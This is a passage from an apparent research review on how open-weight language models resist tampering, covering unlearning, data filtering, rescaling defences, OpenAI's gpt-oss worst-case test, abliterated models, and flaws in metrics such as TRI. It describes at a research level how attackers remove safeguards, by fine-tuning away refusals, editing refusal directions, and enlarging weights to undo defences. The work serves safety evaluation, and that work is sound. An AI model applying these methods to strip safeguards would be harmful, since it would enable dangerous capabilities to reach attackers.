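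Like Deeb and Roger, they use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A; B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B).$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $B$ is known. If $A$ is the result of a fair coin toss, the mutual information is one bit when $B$ is a reliable report of the result and zero when $B$ is unrelated to the toss.

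The argument begins with the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same model. Suppose a model's output depends on two weights only through their product $ab$. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ then behave identically and carry the same information. But a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the product by

$$-\eta\, g\,(a^2 + b^2),$$

where $g$ is the slope of the error with respect to the product. The change is about 50 times larger for the second pair. A guarantee based only on mutual information has to give both versions the same minimum attack time, so it can promise no more than the time needed for the faster one.

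Filtering a random sample of documents out of training makes the mutual information between that sample and the weights zero. But it doesn't limit how much the remaining documents can prepare the model to learn the subject easily, or determine how fast the weights will respond to further training.

Unlearning aims at a stronger condition, in which the model's internal representation reveals nothing about the right answer. The third step is an example that meets this condition and still fails. Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let the right answer be $X$ itself, and let the model compute $aX$ with $a = 0$. The output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. The average squared error is

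$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2,$$

and its slope at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One training step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model is right every time. The example is a toy, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that zero information always means slow recovery.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, found a less extreme gap in a real language model. They applied unlearning methods to a model that had never seen a set of facts about fictional authors, then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. Fine-tuning raised the score for how readily the model reproduced those other facts from 0.032 to 0.257 when the unlearning method was RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 when it was NPO. The RMU version started and finished lower, but both versions still learned.

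### Rescaling the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues then tried the first step of their argument on the strongly filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models. In a transformer, attention scores depend on the product of the query weights and the key weights. Multiplying one set by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the model's answers unchanged, apart from rounding, but alters how the model responds to training. The team fine-tuned four versions on 1,173 WMDP biosecurity questions and tested them on another 100. The figures below come from three runs of 293 steps each.

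| Version | Steps to 60% on training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. In a separate test, with a single run on a small language model after unlearning, rescaling cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

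As in the experiment with English and Korean, models with matching outputs differed in how fast they learned. A model and its rescaled copy would get the same results on a refusal test, but one can take nearly twice as long to fine-tune as the other.

The case against filtering itself is weaker. Rosati and colleagues write at one point that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once parameterization is taken into account. An attacker can rescale either model, so showing this would require comparing the fastest version of each. They sped up only the filtered model and slowed down only the unfiltered one. The sped-up filtered model still finished 6 points behind the original unfiltered model on new questions, though with 100 questions that gap could be chance.

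The attacks also differed. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, while this team trained briefly on the benchmark's own questions, including some whose answers are easy to guess. A model could improve by learning that the longest answer is often right. The filtered model's final score of 45.3% on new questions is about what a model would get by always choosing the longest answer.

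The challenge undermines any claim that missing information guarantees slow recovery. It also means that a difference in training speed, measured with one set of weights, is poor evidence of how much a model knows. It does not undermine the filtered models' lower scores at release, and Rosati and colleagues did not repeat the long attacks that trained models on papers. Elsewhere in their paper, they limit their conclusion to these runs and say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

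### What slowing an attacker can guarantee

If rescaling can slow training without changing a model's answers, a developer could use it as a defence. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out how effective this defence can be.

Training reduces a model's error by moving the weights downhill, and the curvature of the slope limits how far each step can safely go. If the curvature is at most $L$, steps of about $1/L$ are safe, while much longer ones can overshoot and make the error grow. For a well-behaved error function, the best general method that uses only slopes can guarantee an error within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after about

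$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the best one. Raising the curvature a hundredfold makes this number ten times larger. In practice, the required steps can become so small that the computer's limited precision makes them useless.

The team's defence, SpecDef, greatly increases how much certain weight matrices stretch their inputs and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay almost the same, and its scores on general tests changed by about 1 point at most. At the strongest setting, every attempt to restore biosecurity knowledge or train harmful behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B wrecked the model within about ten training steps. SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning in the same way, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

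The paper's main result is that an informed attacker can undo this kind of defence by making the model larger. If the defence has raised the largest stretch to $M$, an attacker who expands the defended part to $k$ times its size can bring it down to

$$M^{1/k}.$$

When $M$ is one million, tripling the model's size reduces the stretch to 100. The defender can multiply $M$ with almost no effort, but each multiplication only modestly increases the model size the attacker needs. On a small chat model, making the defence 100 times stronger raised the size needed to undo it from about 4 to about 10 times that of the defended model.

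The paper also argues that, under standard assumptions about neural networks, enlarging the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit. The result would then apply to every defence that works by making training arbitrarily slow. Such defences can still prevent accidents, since a company fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes has no reason to undo them, but they cannot guarantee security against someone who understands them and can afford a larger model. The paper suggests looking for guarantees outside the weights, for instance in encryption or in hardware that checks what it is running.

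The same team fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model and nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different post-training defence. In its hardest test, the filtered model took about 126 steps to reach 60% on WMDP biosecurity, while the others took between 20 and 66. Filtering did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the original study. The comparison is rough because the base models differ. The 60% target is also higher than the 52.8% that the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored at release, so the attack had to teach new facts or test-taking skills as well as undo the filtering.

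### Removing one capability from a finished model

Filtering requires a developer to know before pretraining what to leave out. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability later would prefer to remove it from the finished model. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods can do this without harming related skills, and whether the removal survives tampering. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, and found that no method met both requirements.

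To remove Perl ability from Qwen3-8B, the team applied RMU to different numbers of layers. Editing one layer removed about half the model's Perl ability in all five runs without exceeding the limits on damage to Python, Bash or general text. Fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of what each run had removed. Editing more layers usually damaged other skills or produced broken output before the team could stop training. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps.

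Two of the experiments concern refusal. In the first, the team trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. The team then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the refusing models whether each was correct. When the right answer was among the suggestions, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. Despite their perfect refusal scores, the models still had knowledge that could be extracted without tampering. However, the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right about as often overall as the refusing models' picks, so an attacker would have gained little here.

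The second experiment compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about film directors. One was ordinary refusal training, and the other also suppressed the model's refusal directions during training so that it would learn to refuse without them. When the team attacked those directions, the ordinary models stopped refusing altogether, while the models trained the second way still refused at least 89% of the questions. Fine-tuning removed this advantage, and by the first check, after eight steps, all six models refused at most 20% of the questions.

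Proud and Fram also found that number formats can distort such tests. Developers often train models with 32-bit numbers and release them with 16-bit ones, and the rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In the gentlest attack on a model that had unlearned Perl, the switch to 16 bits removed 82% of the recovered ability. Stronger attacks kept nearly all their gains, so rounding doesn't protect a released model. But it can make a model look resistant when the test attack is weak.

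## What developers test before releasing weights

Developers can tamper with a model before release to see how it behaves afterwards, but few report doing so. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight language models, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. Six developers mentioned curating training data for safety. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported testing its model after tampering. Some of the others may have run such tests without publishing them.

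Reports that do cover safety have often relied on the model's behaviour as released. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reviewed what three large developers had disclosed. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a brief evaluation in which the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not publish its methods or results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Alibaba nor Meta had tried to remove the safeguards before testing, so the public safety case for Qwen-2.5 relied only on baseline refusal strength.

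### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI instead took the role of an attacker before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal scores are useful but describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

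The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its general ability held up. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, where they gave it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions.

One of the biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it always refused, while human experts score about 20%. After the extra training, the model scored higher than the experts on this test, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Compared with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's o3, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well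 as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The released model had never refused these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. After the training, its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and neither the trained model nor o3 completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

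OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### Danger after tampering is a third quantity

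The gpt-oss study measured how dangerous a model can become, which differs from both refusal strength and recovery cost. Let $K(M, a, c)$ be a model's score on a test of dangerous ability after tampering of type $a$ and amount $c$. If the attacker has a budget $B$, the study was estimating

$$K_{\max}(M) = \max_{a,\; c \,\le\, B} K(M, a, c).$$

Baseline refusal strength hardly affects this maximum. On the test with long written answers, gpt-oss refused everything at first and later outscored the experts. Recovery cost matters only if it is near or above the attacker's budget. Suppose one copy of a model loses its refusals after 10 training steps and another after 10,000. If both are well within that budget, the two copies have about the same $K_{\max}$, although one is a thousand times more resistant.

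There is a good argument for ignoring recovery cost when the attacker is this well funded. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences tested by other teams last only several hundred training steps, which would use a negligible part of a million-dollar budget. Developers of defences, by contrast, often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. Recovery cost matters more for someone with little money or skill, and for a company that weakens a model by accident.

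Casper and colleagues argue that developers must test open models after tampering to assess the models' real risks. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers could overlook dangerous abilities and would have an incentive to add superficial safeguards to score well. They also want the tests to include methods other than fine-tuning, such as pruning and merging models.

The gpt-oss study was narrow by that standard. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets, better tools or further pretraining might have produced a more dangerous model. Their estimate of $K_{\max}$ is therefore a lower bound. But the team did not fine-tune the other open models it used for comparison, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated the danger gpt-oss would add.

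The study also tested the effect of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the team trained both models to comply with harmful requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability, so the reduction had no clear effect. The stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked much better, so halving the data may have left enough for the model to learn from.

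If developers judge each release only by the danger it adds to existing models, a series of releases could also reach a high level of danger without any of them failing the test, because each can be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level, and suggest developing ways to stop users from training models for certain tasks. Tamper resistance would then become important to the release decision, because a developer could no longer argue that the model is fairly harmless without its safeguards.

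### Inkling and Code World Model

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab used a similar test for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, testing by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that it probably would not. It did not think it was enough to show that Inkling was less capable than the leading models, and also considered whether features such as image and audio input, or ease of customisation, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

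Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares refusal scores for Inkling and eight other models. All nine score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, which the card reports so that higher is safer, but between 36.0% and 96.0% on the adversarial prompts in another benchmark, FORTRESS. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score 98.6% on StrongREJECT, but on the FORTRESS prompts Inkling scores 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 36.0%. A near-perfect score on one refusal test is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles harder prompts, even before anyone changes its weights.

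The company also tested versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do in weapons-related fields and cybersecurity without safeguards. Readers of the card can compare how well Inkling and its rivals refuse, but the card gives no scores for the suppressed versions, even though those scores would be more relevant to an open release.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters but does not test tampering. Meta compared the model's abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology with those of three existing open models, including gpt-oss-120b, found no meaningful increase in risk, and released the weights. It did not fine-tune the model maliciously because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it plans to explore such tests in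 future.

That assumption is weak, because a user with no expertise can download a copy that somebody else has already modified. Leaving the safeguards in place also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, and suggested that this may have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hardest group of challenges. The comparison overstates the danger that Code World Model adds if refusals lowered the other models' scores, and understates it if refusals lowered Code World Model's own score.

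### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit so that developers could test models with and without safeguards in a standard way. Ideally, such a test would ask realistic dangerous questions and check the answers against those of experts, but publishing it could itself be dangerous. The toolkit instead combines two separate measurements:

$$E = \text{accuracy on WMDP} \times \text{compliance with harmful requests}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}.$$

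$E$, called the model's effective dangerous capabilities, is only a rough proxy, because a model that guessed at random on every WMDP question and complied with every request would still score about 0.25.

The table shows the formula applied to the published biology scores for Llama 3 models before and after fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | $E$ before | $E$ after | Safety gap |
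|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 81% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. This holds for the smallest and largest models but not for the 70-billion-parameter ones. Llama 3.1 70B has almost the same gap as the 1B model, although by this measure it is twice as dangerous after tampering. Its gap is small because it already complied with 39% of the harmful requests before tampering. The paper's charts omit it and show only Llama 3.3 at that size.

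The gap therefore mixes baseline refusal strength with danger after tampering. A developer could shrink it by making the released model refuse less, without making the tampered model any safer. In the Qwen-2.5 results, the gap grew from 0.03 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.60 at 72 billion, but more than half of that growth came from the larger model's stronger refusals before tampering. For a release decision, $E$ after tampering is more useful than the gap.

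The toolkit can also edit a model's weights to suppress the refusal direction without any training. This raised compliance with the biology requests to 67% for the 1B Llama model, 85% for the 3B model and 98% for the 8B model. Before the edit, the three models scored within 3 points of one another, and the 8B model refused best. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but their baseline scores did not predict the differences after the edit.

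Weight editing also did less damage to the models than harmful fine-tuning did. The 8B model's answers to harmless trivia questions scored 93% for quality originally, 92% after the edit and 70% after harmful fine-tuning. A utility constraint based on these scores would probably rule out the fine-tuned version and keep the edited one. A developer who tried only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate what an attacker can do without making the model less useful.

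Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on 50 safe answers from a collection that includes many refusals of harmful requests, and its compliance with the biology requests still rose from 0% to 74%.

### Modified models in circulation

People outside the laboratories often modify open models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. One common tag is "abliterated", which means that someone edited the weights to suppress refusal. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that new tools had made them much easier to produce.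 The research organisation AI Forensics puts the total number of models on the site in July at over 2.9 million, so the tagged ones make up about 0.2%.

These counts cannot show which original models resist tampering best. People are more likely to modify a model that is popular or small enough to run on their own computers, and one original can have many modified copies. The counts also leave out failed attempts and the effort behind successful ones. Uploaders choose the tags, and a tag doesn't establish how thoroughly the safeguards were removed or whether the model is still useful.

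Modified versions of the same model can also refuse at different rates. Stokel-Walker reports that one modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, according to its uploader. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards in September 2026, the model complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests. The figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but the remaining refusals could reflect the uploader's method as easily as any resistance in GLM-5.3.

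## Measuring the two properties separately

Studies of tampering score resistance in several ways, and which of two models looks more resistant can depend on the score used. Many common scores also depend partly on how often the model refused before the attack, so a correlation between baseline refusal strength and tamper resistance can result solely from how the score is calculated.

### Three scores for one attack

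The simplest score is harmfulness after the attack, $H_1$. It is the most relevant number for a release decision because it measures the model that an attacker ends up with. But it is a poor measure of resistance if the attack was weak. A model that complied with half of all harmful requests before the attack will score badly even if the attack changed nothing.

Subtracting the baseline gives the rise, $H_1 - H_0$, which isolates the damage done by the attack. The rise is a poor choice for studying prediction, however, because it contains the baseline with a minus sign. Suppose that $H_0$ and $H_1$ are unrelated across a set of models and vary by the same amount. Then

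$$\text{corr}(H_0,\; H_1 - H_0) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71.$$

A researcher who correlated baseline scores with the change in score after tampering would conclude that tampering weakens safer models more, even though the baseline did not predict the final score. Models that start out harmful can also look resistant because they have little room to get worse.

A third score corrects for the limited room by giving the share of the possible rise that the attack achieved:

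$$\frac{H_1 - H_0}{H_{\text{ceiling}} - H_0}.$$

The ceiling is the score of the same model with no safeguard. A share of 0 means the attack achieved nothing, and a share of 1 means it removed the safeguard completely. The share becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.90, an error of 0.02 in the final score changes the share by about 0.02 if the model started at 0.02. The same error changes it by about 0.08 if the model started at 0.64, as Mistral-7B-Instruct did in TamperBench.

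The three scores can conflict when applied to real results. The table shows them for several unlearning methods, calculated from figures that Xiao and colleagues published. Each pair of rows compares a method based on MLP Breaking with one based on RMU. The ceiling is the original model's accuracy, 57.6% for cybersecurity and 68.4% for the dates of historical events.

| Subject | Method | Before | After relearning | Rise (points) | Share of possible rise |
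|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 | 45.5% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 | 44.8% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 26.0 | 82.3% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 25.1 | 87.2% |
| Dates | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 5.0 | 11.8% |
| Dates | RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 2.0 | 5.4% |

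In every pair, MLP Breaking has the lower final score and RMU has the smaller rise. The share of the possible rise is almost equal in the top pair, favours MLP Breaking in the middle pair and favours RMU in the bottom pair. For the dates, the choice of score also changes which of the eight methods in the main results ranks first.

Part of the disagreement in the top pair arises because MLP Breaking with CIR started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Nearly 5 points of its rise only brought it back to chance. Measured from 25%, it rose 12.2 points, about the same as the other method's 11.6. The cybersecurity test also had only about 41 held-out questions, so the 6-point gap between the two final scores amounts to two or three questions.

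The ceiling is another source of disagreement. Xiao and colleagues list the original model's accuracy without retraining. Deeb and Roger, whose test they adopted, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. That ceiling is fairer because retraining can also teach a model how to handle the question format.

### Cost to reach a threshold

The recovery cost, $C_\varphi$, is the least tampering needed to bring a model's harmfulness to a chosen level while keeping the model useful. It comes closest to the everyday meaning of resistance, but it too depends on the baseline.

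Rosati and colleagues give a toy example that makes this easy to see. The model has a single weight, and each training step multiplies its error on a harmful example by $(1-\gamma)^2$. If the error starts at $\ell_0$ and the attacker wants to reduce it to $\epsilon$, the number of steps is

$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\log(\ell_0/\epsilon)}{-2\log(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a model that starts with an error of 0.4 takes 18 steps, and one that starts at 0.1 takes 11. Both models learn at the same rate, but the attacker needs seven more steps for the first because it starts with a larger error. The number of steps an attacker needs will therefore tend to correlate with baseline strength even among models whose weights are equally easy to change, so researchers should compare models with similar baselines before they credit one with better resistance.

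Researchers test a model only at intervals, so they know that it crossed the threshold between two tests but not exactly when. Some models never cross it within the budget, and recording a result of "more than 500 steps" as 500, or leaving the model out, would bias any comparison. Statistical methods for survival data, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can handle such results.

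Step counts also need to be converted into money. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats cost as the price of a step times the number of steps, and estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. A step costs more on a larger model, but the post reports no known rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size. An attacker may also prepare the weights before training, for example by rescaling them. Rosati and colleagues leave this preparation out of their step counts and say that any claim about computing cost must account for it separately.

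### The whole curve

Testing at one fixed attack budget can make a defence that only delays harmful fine-tuning look like lasting protection. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and concluded that each was designed around limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a small change in the weights. They then applied six of the defences to four open-weight models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. In each run, they continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points.

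All 72 runs left the model more harmful, with StrongREJECT scores rising by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's. However, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B at every measurement, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability.

Zloczower and colleagues apply a check that researchers already recommend for attacks on other machine-learning systems. The check is to plot the attack's success against its length and confirm that doubling the length doesn't increase success. If the curve is still rising at the last measurement, the final score depends as much on the attack's length as on the model. They also attacked the undefended version of each model in the same way, so readers can see how much of the rise the defence prevented at each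 point.

Researchers who want a single number can take the area under the curve, divided by its length:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T H(t)\,dt.$$

This average reflects both how quickly and how far harmfulness rises, and one noisy measurement has little effect on it. But very different curves can have the same average. A model whose harmfulness climbs steadily from 0 to 0.8 averages 0.4, and so does one whose harmfulness jumps to 0.4 at the first step and stays there, though the second model's safeguard has held up much better by the end. Temporary recoveries also lower the average, even though they don't hinder an attacker who can save the model at its most harmful point.

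### TamperTest's single score

Isabel Dahlgren and Aashiq Muhamed built a score of this kind for *TamperTest*, which they presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 conference. They call it the tamper resistance integral (TRI). At each point in the attack, they multiply the model's safety $S$ by its capability $U$, and they accumulate the product over $T = 500$ fine-tuning steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,U(t)\,dt.$$

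Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests (MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC). The printed formula omits the division by $T$, but the published scores are all below 1 and make sense only with it. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability before accumulating so that a model can't earn a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another. They tested each model every 100 steps under four attacks. The table ranks the eleven models from highest to lowest TRI.

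| Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | None | 0.212 |
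| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

Measuring throughout the attack is better than testing only at the start and end, which would have missed that several models got worse and then partly recovered. But the ranking is hard to accept as a ranking of tamper resistance.

The main problem is that the score includes starting safety. Consider two hypothetical models that both get 70% of the general questions right throughout the attack. The first gets 50% of the biosecurity questions wrong before and throughout the attack, so its TRI is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. The second starts with 75% of the biosecurity questions wrong, and the attack steadily lowers this to 25%. Its average safety is also 0.5, so it gets the same TRI, even though it lost its safeguard completely and the first model had none to lose. Eight of the eleven models in the table are ordinary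 releases with no added tamper defence, and their TRI may largely reflect how much biology they know compared with everything else.

The score also favours models with middling accuracy. If a model's accuracy is $a$ on both the biosecurity and the general questions, the product is $a(1-a)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $a$ is 50% and falls to 0.16 when $a$ is 80%. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that resistance seems unrelated to the number of parameters. That may be true, but a formula that gives lower scores to models that know more overall could also produce this result.

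The product also doesn't distinguish a successful attack from a ruined model. A model with a safety of 0.30 and a capability of 0.65 has become dangerous and is still useful. A model with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.26 performs about as well as guessing. Both products are 0.195, but under a utility constraint, only the attack on the first model succeeded.

TAR's result shows how unreadable answers can distort the score, because *TamperTest* counts every unreadable answer to a biosecurity question as safe. TAR's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only 8.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The more likely explanation is that many of its answers were unreadable and the software marked them wrong, though a model can also score that low by deliberately avoiding the right answers. If TAR's readable answers were guesses, only about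 a third of its answers were readable. Hossain and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem on MMLU-Pro, where 22% of TAR's responses didn't give a letter. *TamperTest* also gives two values for TAR's TRI, 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text, but TAR comes last with either.

Sampling error makes the upper half of the ranking uncertain. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions is

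$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 5 percentage points when $p$ is 50% and $n$ is 100. For a model with a safety of 0.5 and a capability of 0.65, this implies an error of roughly 0.035 in the TRI, and a 95% margin of about 0.07 either way. The top six models are only 0.061 apart. Because Dahlgren and Muhamed used the same questions at every step, repeated testing doesn't remove this error, although using them for every model makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than the margin suggests.

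*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers publish the number of questions and the standard error next to each score. According to the paper, the simple formula for the standard error can greatly underestimate it when questions come in related groups. On two popular benchmarks, accounting for the groups more than tripled some standard errors.

TRI also depends on the attack's settings. Changing one setting lowered the TRI of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022, from 0.314 to 0.292, which would move it from fifth place to sixth. (A caption in the paper gives the difference as less than 0.02.) The drop is small compared with the full range of scores, as Dahlgren and Muhamed reasonably point out, but it is more than four times the 0.005 by which the model with latent adversarial training beat its undefended baseline. Those two models also had different bases, since the defended one was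 built on Llama 3 and the baseline was a Llama 3.1 model.

### Worst case and average

A model has a different curve for each kind of attack, and researchers have to combine them somehow. For $m$ attacks at the same cost, the usual choices are

$$H_{\text{worst}} = \max_a H(M, a, c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_a H(M, a, c).$$

The worst case better indicates the danger from a determined attacker, who needs only one method that works. Hossain and colleagues also report the average over malicious attacks, which they treat as a sign of how long an attacker might have to search for such a method.

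A model's average resistance depends on which attacks are tested. Adding weak attacks makes every model look more resistant, and a good average can hide a complete failure against one attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's biosecurity safeguard held up well on average across 26 attacks, although LoRA largely broke it.

The worst case has the opposite problem, because it can only rise as researchers try more attacks. Chance alone can raise it. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of 5 runs will be about 3.5 points above the mean on average, and the highest of 40 about 6.5 points above. A model attacked 40 times will therefore look about 3 points worse than an identical one attacked 5 times. Researchers should spend the same effort attacking every model, and repeat the highest-scoring attack with new random seeds before publishing its score.

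### Separating refusal from content

Two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in how harmful their answers are. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) measured both refusal and harmful content in three defended versions of Llama-2-7B. One used Vaccine, which trains the model to stay safe when its internal activations shift. Another used Booster, which makes the weights less responsive to a simulated harmful update. The third used both. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the content from 0 to 1, with lower scores for safer text.

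| Defence | Refusals before attack | Refusals after | Content score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and Booster | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |
| Vaccine | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |

Before the attack, the three versions' refusal rates were too close to tell them apart. Afterwards, the version with only Booster still refused most often, but the one with the combined defence produced the safest text. Which defence looks best therefore depends on whether a study measures refusals or the safety of the text.

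The experiment is too small to show which defence is better on either measure. It used ten prompts and one run per defence, so the gap between 50% and 20% is three responses. A second run of the combined defence kept 40% of its refusals. Akram and colleagues acknowledge these limits and estimate that telling 50% from 20% reliably would take about forty prompts per defence.

They also document how a composite score can go wrong. Their "resilience" score combines harmfulness before the attack, harmfulness after it, and the refusal rate after it:

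$$\max\!\left(0,\; 50 - \tfrac{H_1}{2}\right) + \max\!\left(0,\; 25 - \tfrac{H_1 - H_0}{2}\right) + \tfrac{R_1}{4}.$$

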